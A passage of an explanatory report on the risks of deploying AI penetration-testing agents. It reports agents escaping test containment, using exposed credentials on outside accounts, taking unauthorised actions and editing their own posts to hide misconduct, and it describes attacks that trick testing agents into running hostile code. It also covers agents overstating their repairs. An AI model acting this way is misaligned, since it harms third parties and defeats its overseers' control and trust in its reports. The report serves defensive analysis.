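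Enforced limits can fail too. OpenAI's agents got past the ones in its test environment. Network controls are software, and testing agents are built to find flaws in software. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop a single compromised part from opening a way, by itself, to the internet or to other internal networks.

The ceramics shop's owner can stop the agent's machine from contacting the payment service, but the shop's website contacts that service with every order, so an agent that places test orders would still reach it indirectly. To prevent this, the owner must also limit access rights, for example by connecting the website to a test account in which no real money moves.

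### A test copy or the live system

The agent can break things on a test copy without disrupting the business, so the deployer can allow it to do more there. But a copy costs money and never quite matches the original. The ceramics shop would have copied its website and database and left out the forgotten admin page, so the test would have missed the worst weakness. A test of the live system would find it, but could lose orders or damage records. The deployer can reasonably limit destructive tests to the copy and use the live system only to confirm what the agent can check safely.

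The deployer also has to isolate the copy from the live system. If the shop's copy kept the shared login, an agent working on the copy could still issue refunds from the real payment account. Unexplained traffic between the two systems is a sign that the separation has failed. Findings that developers can't reproduce on the live system suggest that the copy is out of date. Damage from a live test, such as slow pages or failed orders, looks like any other fault, so customer support staff need to know when a test is running.

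AISI faced a similar choice between realism and containment, and gave its agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A company that buys a testing agent faces the same problem whenever the vendor switches to a newer model, because the limits set for the old model may not contain the new one.

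### Which credentials to lend, and for how long

Without a login, the agent sees only what a stranger would see. A login lets it check for flaws that can be serious, such as whether one customer can read another's orders or a junior employee can issue refunds. But the agent, or anyone who takes control of it, can then do whatever the login allows. ZwillGen's testers often find that an agent's identity has far more authority than its job requires.

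Creating new accounts for the test is safer than lending the agent an employee's. Each account should have only the access the test needs and should expire when the test ends. An agent that tests continuously needs access every day, so its deployer has to choose between a permanent login and short-lived ones that the system issues for each run. Short-lived logins take more work to set up, but a stolen one soon stops working. If somebody uses a test account outside test hours, or from a machine other than the agent's, the deployer should assume the credential has leaked.

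The deployer should also decide what happens when the agent finds a credential it wasn't given. Using it would show how far an attacker could get, which is much of the purpose of a penetration test, but the credential may open something that belongs to someone else, as the ceramics shop's shared login does. OpenAI's agents got into the four outside accounts with credentials they had found exposed in public. The safer default is for the agent to record the credential and wait for a person to decide whether to use it.

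### Which actions need a person's approval

An agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, and a person who has to approve every one will soon stop reading them. An agent that needs no approval works faster, but nobody catches its mistakes. Most deployers will want to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that affect outsiders. Jungco's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* recommends approval for code changes and external communications, both of which featured in the AISI incident. Changes to live data should also require approval.

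Approval steps are often weaker than they look. ZwillGen warns that an agent may split a serious action into ordinary-looking steps, or describe a request so narrowly that the approver misses its effect. The approver therefore needs to see the agent's goal and previous actions as well as the next step. An approver who approves every request within seconds has probably stopped checking.

Human approval prevents harm only if the approver wants to avoid it. Happe and colleagues call it "a safety measure, not a security one", meaning that it prevents accidents by honest users but doesn't restrain malicious ones. Suppose the agent asks to refund 400 orders to prove that a flaw is real. The owner of the ceramics shop would refuse, but a thief running the same agent against the shop would approve because the thief wants the refunds. If the agent were open-source, the thief could also delete the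 approval step.

An approval step offers slightly more protection inside a company. If one employee starts the test and another approves the risky actions, a dishonest insider needs an accomplice. But Happe and colleagues expect many companies to give up this oversight, because they think companies prefer agents that run without interruption.

### Logs and monitoring

A detailed log lets the deployer reconstruct what the agent did and answer an outsider's complaint. ZwillGen recommends keeping timestamped records of the agent's instructions, plans, tool use and changes of strategy. Attackers may want to steal such a log, but leaving out passwords and customer data makes theft much less dangerous while preserving most of the log's value. Some deployers will be tempted to record very little instead.

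The agent must not be able to alter its own log. When someone publicly challenged the code AISI's agent had submitted, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A gap in the log while the agent is running is reason enough to stop the test.

Somebody also has to read the log, or have software read it. Anthropic had records of its three incidents but discovered the incidents only when OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either. AISI learned of its incident from general network monitoring, because it had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

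OpenAI had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In both California's and OpenAI's accounts, Hugging Face noticed the attack first. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI cites its own alert on 19 July, which it connected to the intrusion the next day.

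Monitoring of this kind takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI puts the figure at roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses, SecurityWeek reports. The ceramics shop couldn't build anything similar, but an alert whenever the agent tries to contact an address outside its list would cost very little.

### Who can stop the run

Letting anyone on duty stop a test will waste some tests, but that is usually a smaller loss than having the agent keep running while the one senior person allowed to stop it is asleep. Restarting should be harder and require someone who knows why the test stopped. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

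For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Agents can act faster than that. The Cairn agents at the East Asian university needed only about 11 minutes for their exploit.

By November OpenAI had automated more of the response. Work now pauses automatically if a research model reaches the internet, and a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a person ordering a halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

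The owner of the ceramics shop ran the agent over a weekend, possibly with nobody watching. One employee with a phone and a way to disconnect the agent's machine would have been enough. The stop is worth practising before the test begins, because if any activity continues after the stop, the switch doesn't work.

The agent also needs a rule for when to give up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some of AISI's agents wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed, although others went beyond what was permitted even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task looks impossible.

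A deployer can limit the agent's hours and spending, and can tell it that finding nothing is an acceptable result. A tight limit may stop the agent before it succeeds, since the agents in the university case got in only after failing for most of a day. If spending keeps rising but the agent adds nothing new to the map, the limit is probably too loose.

### OpenAI's agents test their own containment

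OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test its containment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Teams of models try to escape or reach the internet, EconoTimes reports, and OpenAI trains its research models without live internet access.

Permission is simple here because OpenAI owns most of what the agents attack, but the other choices become harder. An agent that succeeds has got past a barrier meant to contain it, so OpenAI needs a second barrier behind the first. The record of a successful attempt is also a guide to escaping OpenAI's systems, so the company has to keep it from the models as well as outsiders.

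OpenAI has good reason to run these tests. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had already tightened its controls over the summer. During that period, it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

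OpenAI doesn't claim that its barriers are impossible to breach. When models test the barriers and find no way out, the result is hard to interpret, because models that share much of their training may overlook the same flaws, and a misaligned model might not report everything it finds. Human testers or another developer's models could check some of these results.

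## Protecting the agent and its records from outsiders

The deployer has to protect a testing agent from outsiders, as well as limit its targets and permissions to protect other people. The agent needs this protection because it stores valuable records and spends much of its time reading material that strangers may have written.

### What a thief would take

After a weekend test, the owner of the ceramics shop has four kinds of record to guard:

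- the system map
- working credentials, including the test accounts, any login the agent found along the way, and the key that pays for its use of an AI model
- findings that nobody has fixed yet, often with steps for reproducing them
- logs, which can contain anything the agent saw, such as a customer's address or a password

After a theft, the owner should change the passwords first, because that makes the stolen ones useless within minutes, while repairing the flaws may take weeks. The owner can easily forget to change the model key because it gives no access to the shop's systems, but a thief could use it to run agents against other people at the shop's expense.

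Logs can reveal a whole operation. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) could describe one intrusion from both sides because the attacker's logs had leaked. A legitimate tester's logs would reveal just as much about a client to an outsider.

Some apparently legitimate testers have left such records in the open. While looking for criminals' panels, Snorre Fagerland also found "a considerable number" of tests that seemed legitimate and that anyone could view. Such open panels show the targets, the weaknesses the agents have found, account secrets and keys, and whether a break-in has succeeded. Fagerland did not name the testers or count their clients, so the number of companies at risk is unknown. He found the panels through commercial search engines that catalogue internet-connected machines, without any hacking.

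Criminals are just as careless. One panel showed a credential that gave full control of the server where an attacker kept stolen data. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counts 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 exposed consoles. These totals show how often people install a testing agent without hiding its control page, but they don't measure how many criminals use ARTEX.

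A deployer can prevent this leak by requiring a login and keeping the panel off the public internet. A company that hires outside testers can't check this as easily, because the records are on the testers' machines. Before the test, the company should ask where the map will be stored, who can open it and when the testers will delete it.

### Two earlier thefts from defenders

In December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that attackers had stolen the tools its own testers used to imitate hackers. FireEye believed a government was behind the theft. The attackers also looked for information about FireEye's government customers. None of the stolen tools contained a zero-day. FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that help security software recognise the tools, and a list of the known flaws to fix first. It later traced the break-in to a tampered update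 of Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds that thousands of other organisations used.

Publishing detection rules suited FireEye's loss because a stolen tool looks much the same wherever it is used, so one rule can protect everyone. A stolen system map describes a single organisation, and publishing a warning about its contents would only make things worse. A consultancy that lost 50 clients' maps would have to contact each client, and each would have to make its own repairs.

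In April 2026 attackers tampered with KICS, a free tool from the security company Checkmarx that checks companies' system setup files for dangerous settings. The altered version appeared in the tool's official repository on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. VPNCentral's *Checkmarx KICS Docker repo compromised in supply chain attack that exposed secrets* reports that it encrypted the scan results and sent them to the attackers. It also reports that the tool still scanned normally, so a user who checked only that the scanner worked would not have noticed the tampering.

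Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Docker disabled the altered versions of KICS, restored the last good one, suspended the account that had published them and notified the small number of affected users. Docker also told anyone who had run the scanner where it could reach credentials to replace them immediately. KICS reads only configuration files, but a tampered testing agent could send the attacker a map of the whole system, with proof of which weaknesses can be exploited.

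### Why an agent may obey what it reads

A thief may be able to get the records by tricking the agent into handing them over. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Software can mark where the instructions end and a web page begins, and developers train models to respect the marks. But training doesn't guarantee that a model will do so, and it can still follow an instruction written on the page. By contrast, a programmer can write ordinary database software so that it never runs a customer's name as a command.

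Testing agents are harder to protect than most other agents. An assistant that summarises email has no reason to run a program it receives in a message, so its maker can forbid that. A testing agent downloads files, tries logins and runs unfamiliar code as part of its job. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, Pasquini and Bazyli consider it harder in security testing than in other settings to tell whether an action attacks the target or the tester.

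Even when a deployer tests only its own systems, its agent reads text written by strangers. The ceramics shop's owner controls the website, but customers write the product reviews and order notes, and the site probably includes software packages from outsiders. An earlier intruder could also have left text for the agent to read. The danger is greater for a consultancy that tests clients' systems, and greater still for a company that uses an agent to decide whether a stranger's code is safe.

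*Double Agents*, a July 2026 study by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, tested agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI. Milanov and Khlaaf asked the agents to check untrusted open-source code for security problems, a use that companies often advertise. Instructions hidden in the code led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, and the agents' existing safety measures did not stop this.

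The study is a proof of concept. It shows that the attack is possible against well-known products, but deployers can't use it to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

### Twelve agents against a hostile target

A broader test came from Cracken, a company that sells AI security testing. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source testing agents with seven language models, extending earlier work on ten agents. They assumed a fairly weak attacker who controls only the system under test and knows nothing about the tester. They also made the agents harder to attack by turning on optional protections and replacing default passwords.

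In their main attack, the target offers the agent something that looks useful for its task, and the agent runs it. The attack contains no hidden instructions. Pasquini and Bazyli write in their slides that "you don't need a prompt injection when you have a good story". The attack succeeded almost every time, even against leading models of the period such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| What the attacker could do | Agents affected, out of 12 |
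|---|---|
| Run code in the place where the agent runs its tools | 12 |
| Turn the agent against other targets | 12 |
| Steal secrets, at least the keys to the AI model | 11 |
| Keep some influence after the operator resets the agent | 11 |
| Get from the agent to the operator's own machine or its network | 10 |

Three of the ten agents in the last row had no sandbox, a closed compartment that separates a program from the rest of the computer. The other nine of the 12 agents had one, but seven of those sandboxes failed to protect the operator, although in one case the attacker reached only the machine's network. In most cases, the designers had given the sandbox too much access or connected it too closely to the parts outside. A product description that mentions a sandbox is therefore weak evidence that the agent protects its operator.

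The two exceptions were Artemis and STRIX. Pasquini and colleagues found no reliable way to reach the operator's machine through either, though another attacker might. Cracken has a commercial interest in showing that free competitors are unsafe, but the results include the exact versions tested, so the tools' makers can check them. The results apply to the software as it stood in June, and some of it may have improved since.

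*ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that NebuSec, an AI security company, sent unmodified copies of ARTEX to decoy websites and got its own code to run in 33 of 36 attempts, once within 27 seconds. A decoy NebuSec added later succeeded in all eight runs. The code ran in the same compartment as the operator's passwords and keys. Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, reached that compartment by a different route. In its one documented run, the agent first rejected the harmful program as unsafe, then ran it after Baldur's server misled it.

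NebuSec chose the scenarios itself, so its 92% success rate doesn't predict how many agents a defender would catch in practice. Neither company showed how to get from the compartment to the machine it runs on, but Pasquini and colleagues did for most of their agents.

NebuSec also planted eight direct instructions in the decoys. ARTEX downloaded seven of them and obeyed none, which may be NebuSec's most useful result. The agents that Milanov and Khlaaf tested did follow planted instructions, so agents differ in how well they resist them. But a filter for suspicious instructions, or a model that is good at ignoring them, solves only part of the problem, because an agent that ignores every instruction from an outsider can still choose to run the outsider's program.

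The same weakness affects criminals' agents, and Pasquini and colleagues have published a defensive system that uses it to deceive AI attackers. They model an attacker who strikes back at the tester, which will rarely happen when a company tests its own website. They argue that the results matter even without such an attacker, because a hallucination or planning error could lead an agent to do the same damage. That is plausible for the destructive actions, but an agent is unlikely to send the map by accident to someone who wants it.

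### Tampered copies

An attacker can also alter the agent before the deployer installs it. In November, The Hacker News reported that a ready-to-run copy of ARTEX contained a backdoor, which gives someone else hidden access. People who download an attack tool from an unfamiliar source are easy targets because they expect it to behave like malware and may turn off the security software that would flag it.

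ThreatBook gave a related warning on 26 November, when it withdrew the open-source version of CyberStrikeAI. It told users to question the safety and reliability of forks, which are independent copies that other people can change. CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks before the withdrawal, and The Hacker News found some still available afterwards. The advice is sound, because without the original, users lose the easiest way to check whether a copy matches it. However, most forks of any popular program are harmless, and ThreatBook has a reason to discourage these because it now sells a closed version to verified companies.

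Official sources aren't always safe either. On 19 March 2026, attackers broke into the system that Aqua Security uses to build and publish Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner. They used stolen credentials to put altered versions on Docker Hub, including the one tagged "latest", according to daily.dev. The altered scanner searched for cloud logins and other secrets. A second wave followed on 22 March, and Docker and Aqua had removed the altered versions by the next day. Anyone who had run one in a container that could control the host's other containers had to treat the whole machine as compromised.

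The usual defence is to request software by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different file. Docker recommends this to KICS users and warns that downloading a clean copy doesn't remove bad copies already stored on a company's machines.

A digest guarantees only that the file hasn't changed, so a deployer that recorded the digest of a bad version will keep fetching that version. A digital signature adds evidence of who published the file, but an attacker who controls the publisher's build system may be able to sign as the publisher. Waiting a week before installing a new version would have avoided both waves of the Trivy attack. The same wait would also delay fixes for flaws in the tool itself, so a deployer needs a way to install those fixes sooner.

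### Separating the part that thinks from the part that acts

Pasquini and colleagues begin their design by assuming that an attacker will eventually take over the worker, the part of the agent that interacts with the target. The worker runs commands, downloads files and receives the target's replies. The orchestrator plans the test, keeps the memory and holds the keys. In many of the 12 agents, the two were close together or shared files, so an attacker who captured the worker could soon reach the orchestrator.

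In the proposed design, the worker holds no secrets. When a tool needs a key, the orchestrator makes the request on its behalf. The worker and orchestrator communicate through only two channels, one for commands and their results and one for files, and the orchestrator treats everything it receives as potentially hostile. The deployer wipes the worker after each test. A few tools need special network privileges, so each runs in its own compartment and accepts only a short list of requests.

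A filter outside the worker enforces the list of permitted targets. Its position matters because an attacker who already controls the worker doesn't have to send commands through a check that comes before it. Seven of the 12 agents had some kind of guardrail, but these mostly checked a command before the worker received it. A code review by Café Security Research found a similar fault in ARTEX, which enforces scope on its own records but not on the commands its agents run, The Hacker News reports.

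This design would limit the damage from most of the attacks that Pasquini and colleagues carried out, but a captured worker can still attack any system the filter permits, which for the ceramics shop means its own website. The software that keeps keys outside the worker can also have flaws. Docker sells a sandbox for AI coding agents. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes how an attacker could have used a malicious add-on update to obtain developers' keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. The sandbox's logs would not have shown the theft. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November.

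How to protect the agent's memory is the least settled question. If the agent records something false or hostile in its map, that entry can influence the next test, even after the deployer has wiped the worker. A person can approve rare changes, such as a new skill the agent has written for itself, but the agent updates its memory too often for anyone to review every entry. Pasquini and colleagues know of no reliable automatic check and suggest carrying over as little as possible between tests. If an agent tests continuously, its deployer has to give up some of the benefit of that memory or accept the risk.

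One compromise is to carry over from one test to the next only the entries that ordinary software can confirm, such as which machines exist and which software versions they run. The agent would have to form its suspicions again each time, which costs more in model fees, but a false entry would last for only one test.

### Credentials, storage and deletion

Isolation protects the deployer's machines, but the records need their own protection. Short-lived credentials don't stop a thief who acts at once, since even a login that expires after an hour lasts far longer than the 27 seconds NebuSec needed. Limiting what a credential can access therefore matters more than making it expire quickly. For example, a test account that can read only invented customer data is nearly useless to a thief, even if it never expires.

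The deployer should store the map and the findings away from the machine that runs the tests, under a separate login. The agent has to read some of the map to plan during a test, but it can work with only the part that covers its current target. The shop's agent could test the website without seeing the entry about the shared login, although it would then be less likely to notice how the two combine. A person, or a second agent with no contact with the target, therefore has to look at the whole map afterwards.

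Setting a deletion date for the agent's records limits how much a thief can find, though it doesn't help with copies already stolen. The owner of the ceramics shop could delete the reproduction steps for each flaw once a developer has confirmed the repair, and the rest of the map when the next test replaces it. The owner may have to keep logs longer in case an outsider complains. Deleting the main copy is rarely enough, since findings also end up in emails, backups and the tickets developers use to track their work. If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor's copies need to be deleted too.

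A small business can manage a simple version of these protections. Its owner could rent a separate machine for the weekend, put only the agent and its test accounts on it, move the results off on Monday morning and then erase the machine.

### Whether critical systems should use these agents

The AI Now Institute doubts that such measures are enough where failure could endanger lives or national security. It holds that models can't separate untrusted data from safe instructions because of their architecture, and that no current protection removes the problem. It advises organisations not to use AI agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

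Pasquini and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. Like AI Now, they think nobody can fully prevent a model from being manipulated, so they assume from the start that the worker is compromised. But they believe a deployer can confine the damage, while AI Now expects deployers to struggle with any remedy outside the model. AI Now also rejects human approval as a remedy, because people under time pressure trust the machine too readily or tire of its requests.

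AI Now opposes any agent that reads untrusted data and meets at least one of three conditions: it can run arbitrary code, it can reach security-critical systems, or its output feeds an unprotected automatic process or informs decisions about security or safety. Nearly every testing agent meets the first condition, but good isolation removes most of the danger because the hostile code runs in a disposable environment. Isolation can also cut off the agent's access to security-critical systems entirely.

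The third condition is harder to meet because people use a testing agent's reports to make security decisions. An attacker who controls the worker can make it report that a weak system is sound, and isolation doesn't prevent this. A developer can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, but can't check a report of no flaws that way. An operator of a critical system can reduce this risk by treating the agent's findings as leads and never relaxing another defence because of a clean result. The agent can then still waste staff time on false leads, but it can't leave the operator much less well informed than before.

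AI Now's advice is too broad if it covers an agent that works on an isolated copy under that rule. For an agent with access to a live critical system, the advice is right for now. Pasquini and colleagues tested nine sandboxes, and seven failed. OpenAI, which knows far more about containing agents than most power companies do, lost control of its own in July. A water company could reasonably let an agent test a copy of its billing website on a network with no route to the pumps, but it should not give the same agent a login to the pumps' control system.

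## Weighing the help to defenders against the help to attackers

A water company can keep testing agents away from its pumps, but attackers may still send their own. The company's safety therefore depends partly on whether better agents help defenders or attackers more. Security specialists argued about this long before AI, when they disagreed over publishing exploits and teaching people to hack. The case for worrying about testing agents has four premises:

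1. Defenders need to know what an attacker could do to their systems.
2. Anyone who builds a tool to find this out has also built a tool for attacking.
3. Attackers will get that tool, or one like it.
4. Attackers gain more from it, because they pay less for each attempt, move faster and ignore the law.

If all four premises are true, people who build testing agents to protect others will mostly help attackers. Refusing to build them would not solve this problem, because defenders would lose the knowledge and attackers could still build their own.

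Attackers get the tools, as the autumn's campaigns with Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX showed. The other premises are true of some defenders but much less true of others.

### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits that Anthropic model with finding 271 of them, which accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, using Mythos Preview, other models and older methods in roughly equal parts.

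Mozilla's system gives each agent one file to search. The agent has to write a test case that triggers the flaw it suspects, which eliminates most false alarms. Earlier experiments, in which models only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be useful. The system also removes duplicates before developers start repairs. One of the flaws Mozilla has described publicly was 15 years old, and another was 20.

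Mozilla's 423 fixes can't be counted as 423 prevented break-ins, because even a high-severity flaw is rarely enough by itself to take over Firefox. Mozilla gave that rating to 180 of the 271 flaws, meaning that something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger them, but an attacker would still have to get through all of the browser's several layers of defence. In the logs, the agents repeatedly tried one escape route that Mozilla had closed in an earlier redesign.

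Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether a flaw is exploitable. It assumes that any serious memory error might be, and fixes it. This weakens the premise about what defenders need to know, at least for a company that writes its own software. Mozilla had to know where the flaws were and how to trigger them, but it didn't have to turn them into attacks, which is the most dangerous step.

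A hospital that runs other companies' software has more use for that step. It can't repair the code, it may have hundreds of updates waiting, and it has to decide which to install first. A working exploit would show which flaw lets someone in.

### Whether attacking and repairing are the same skill

*The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested 19 models against 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a publicly known flaw alongside one or three secure programs. The agent received the server's address and some common tools, including Metasploit, but no information about what the server was running. A server counted as beaten if the agent gained control of it in at least one of three tries. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest. The newest model tested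 dates from December 2025, so current models would probably do better.

The models that did well generally also did well on LiveBench, a test of general ability. The correlation was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others, where 1 would be a perfect match. If attacking skill comes with general ability, a security company that decides not to build a testing agent keeps little from attackers, who can put the next general model into a scaffold they already have.

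*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The benchmark contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. OpenAI's agents were working on this benchmark when they broke into Hugging Face. In May, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. An attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average, or roughly $260 per success counting the failures.

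Wang and colleagues had switched off some standard protections for those runs. When they repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, Mythos Preview still solved 45 and GPT-5.5 solved 21. The May scores soon went out of date. By the July incident, OpenAI's models had solved most of the tasks at least once, though probably with more attempts.

Neither benchmark measures repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on both exploiting flaws and repairing them. A model may have been trained on the solution to a public flaw, so the study used five software environments with unpublished solutions. Some contained flaws that the researchers had reported privately and the makers had not yet fixed. Preset programs, rather than an AI judge, scored each exploit and each repair from 0 to 1. A repair also had to leave the software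 working. The averages cover seven combinations of model and scaffold.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher in both environments. Equal attack and repair scores don't represent equal skill, and Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, so the table can't show whether attack or repair has the advantage in general. It does show that the result depends on the flaw. The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.04 and 0.22.

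A second part of the study used 209 published flaws. GPT-5.5 triggered 201 of them and repaired 178. GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly as good at repair, fixing 175, but much weaker at attack, triggering only 161. The premise that a defensive tool is also an attacking tool is therefore too strong. The skills overlap, but a developer might be able to give defenders a model that repairs well and attacks less well, although this one comparison doesn't show how to build such a model deliberately.

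### Repairs that don't hold

Heldt and colleagues also let an attacking agent respond to repairs. The defending agent changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker, which could read the change, won 115 of them. But the attacker also won if the repair broke the program or didn't build, and the researchers examined only five defender-first rounds in detail, so it is unknown how many repairs the attacker actually got around.

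More useful evidence comes from 524 periods of testing in which the original exploit had stopped working. In 92 of them, or 18%, another exploit still succeeded. That figure is rough, because some of these periods came before a repair was finished and many came from the same sessions. Still, the result is a good reason to test a repair with more than the exploit that prompted it.

The agents also overestimated their own repairs. On the nonpublic tasks, nine of the 12 repairs that agents reported as complete did not receive full marks. Hints about where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments, and defenders can often supply such hints because they know their own code.

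### Why a benchmark rate is not a breach rate

GPT-5.5 triggered 96% of the published flaws that Heldt and colleagues gave it. On ExploitGym, it turned 13% of flaws into working exploits, and about 2% when the standard protections were on. The two tests used different flaws, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from how each defines success. Reporting any of these numbers as "AI's hacking success rate" would be misleading.

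Benchmarks also use targets that are known to have a flaw. Every server in the study by Luo and colleagues had one that could give an attacker full control. Suppose only one real server in ten has such a flaw. A model that breaks into 69% of the test servers would then break into about 7% of real ones, even if nobody was defending them.

Real networks usually have some defences. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) notes that agents do much worse when a firewall filters their requests, error messages are unusual or the connection is unreliable. Most serious attacks also involve more than getting into one machine. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) puts success rates below 10% on tests that cover several machines, because an agent that can do each step may still fail to combine them. The best models have already gone further. Happe and colleagues cite an AISI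 report that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

A benchmark can also understate the danger. ExploitGym counts a success only if the agent uses the flaw it was given, but an attacker will use any flaw that works. Mythos Preview broke in 226 times, including 69 times through a different flaw. Luo and colleagues stopped their agents after a set time, such as 40 minutes, whereas a successful break-in at one of the online shops typically took 23 hours. An attacker can also give up on a hard target and try many others.

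These errors are in opposite directions, and nobody knows their size well enough to convert a benchmark success rate into a rate of real break-ins. Benchmarks are good for comparing models and tracking how fast they improve, but measuring how often companies are broken into requires records of real attacks.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

When someone finds a flaw in a published product, the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. A different counter recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's count is also higher than the revised forecast of roughly 66,000 that APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported in July.

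VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI, and says that attackers exploit a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. Because the total is growing, a steady share means that attackers are exploiting more flaws. If that share held until mid-November, they had exploited about 1,400 this year, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list of exploited flaws in all of 2025.

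The share itself is shaky. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, refuses to divide exploited flaws by recorded ones. More organisations may now issue CVE numbers, so the catalogue would have grown somewhat even if nobody had found more flaws. It is safer to compare how fast each count is growing:

- Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year by the count of Talos, Cisco's security research group. Additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.
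- Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's news report *Google* (2026).

The totals differ because the organisations use different standards of proof, but each total shows that attackers are exploiting more flaws than before. In the Talos comparison, the number of recorded flaws grew much faster than the number exploited.

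Flaws found with AI's help don't seem to be unusually dangerous. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's review of the first half of the year, Garrity (2026) traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws. Evidence of exploitation often appears months later, so the number will probably rise.

All these counts have a bigger limitation when used to judge testing agents. The catalogue covers flaws in published products, so a mistake in one company's own website or settings is never counted. A flaw that lets attackers into one clinic also counts the same as a flaw that lets them into ten thousand. Break-ins could therefore rise a great deal without much change in the catalogue.

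### The case for building offensive agents

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, accept that defensive knowledge and attacking capability come together, and conclude that defenders should build the capability first. They argue that a shortage of skilled people used to protect most organisations, because attackers either spent their time on a few valuable targets or used crude tools against everyone. An agent removes that shortage and can make a profit even if most of its attacks fail. The paper appeared in February, and the campaign against online shops closely fitted this description.

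Zhuo and colleagues don't expect safeguards inside models to stop attackers, who can remove them from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. They propose training agents to attack, under three controls. Developers would test each version and decide where it may run based on its measured ability. The strongest agents would work only in audited test ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems with a tamper-evident log of every action. Other agents, limited to detection and repair, would learn from the results, and only these defensive agents would be released to the public.

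The obvious objection is that the plan would create the most capable attacking agents anyone could make and then depend on the kind of containment that failed in the July incidents, which happened in test environments run by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Separating the repair skill is also unproven. The results for GPT-5.3-Codex suggest that it is possible, but the repairs in the same study were weak, so the defensive agents would probably need a lot of human checking.

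Zhuo and colleagues could answer that general models pose the danger whether or not anyone trains an attacking agent. Happe and colleagues report that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work, and the correlations that Luo and colleagues found also support this argument. It is a good argument for building secure test ranges, since developers have to measure their general models somewhere. It is a weaker argument for training agents specifically to attack, because defenders can use general models if those models acquire the skill anyway.

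### Whether attackers gain first

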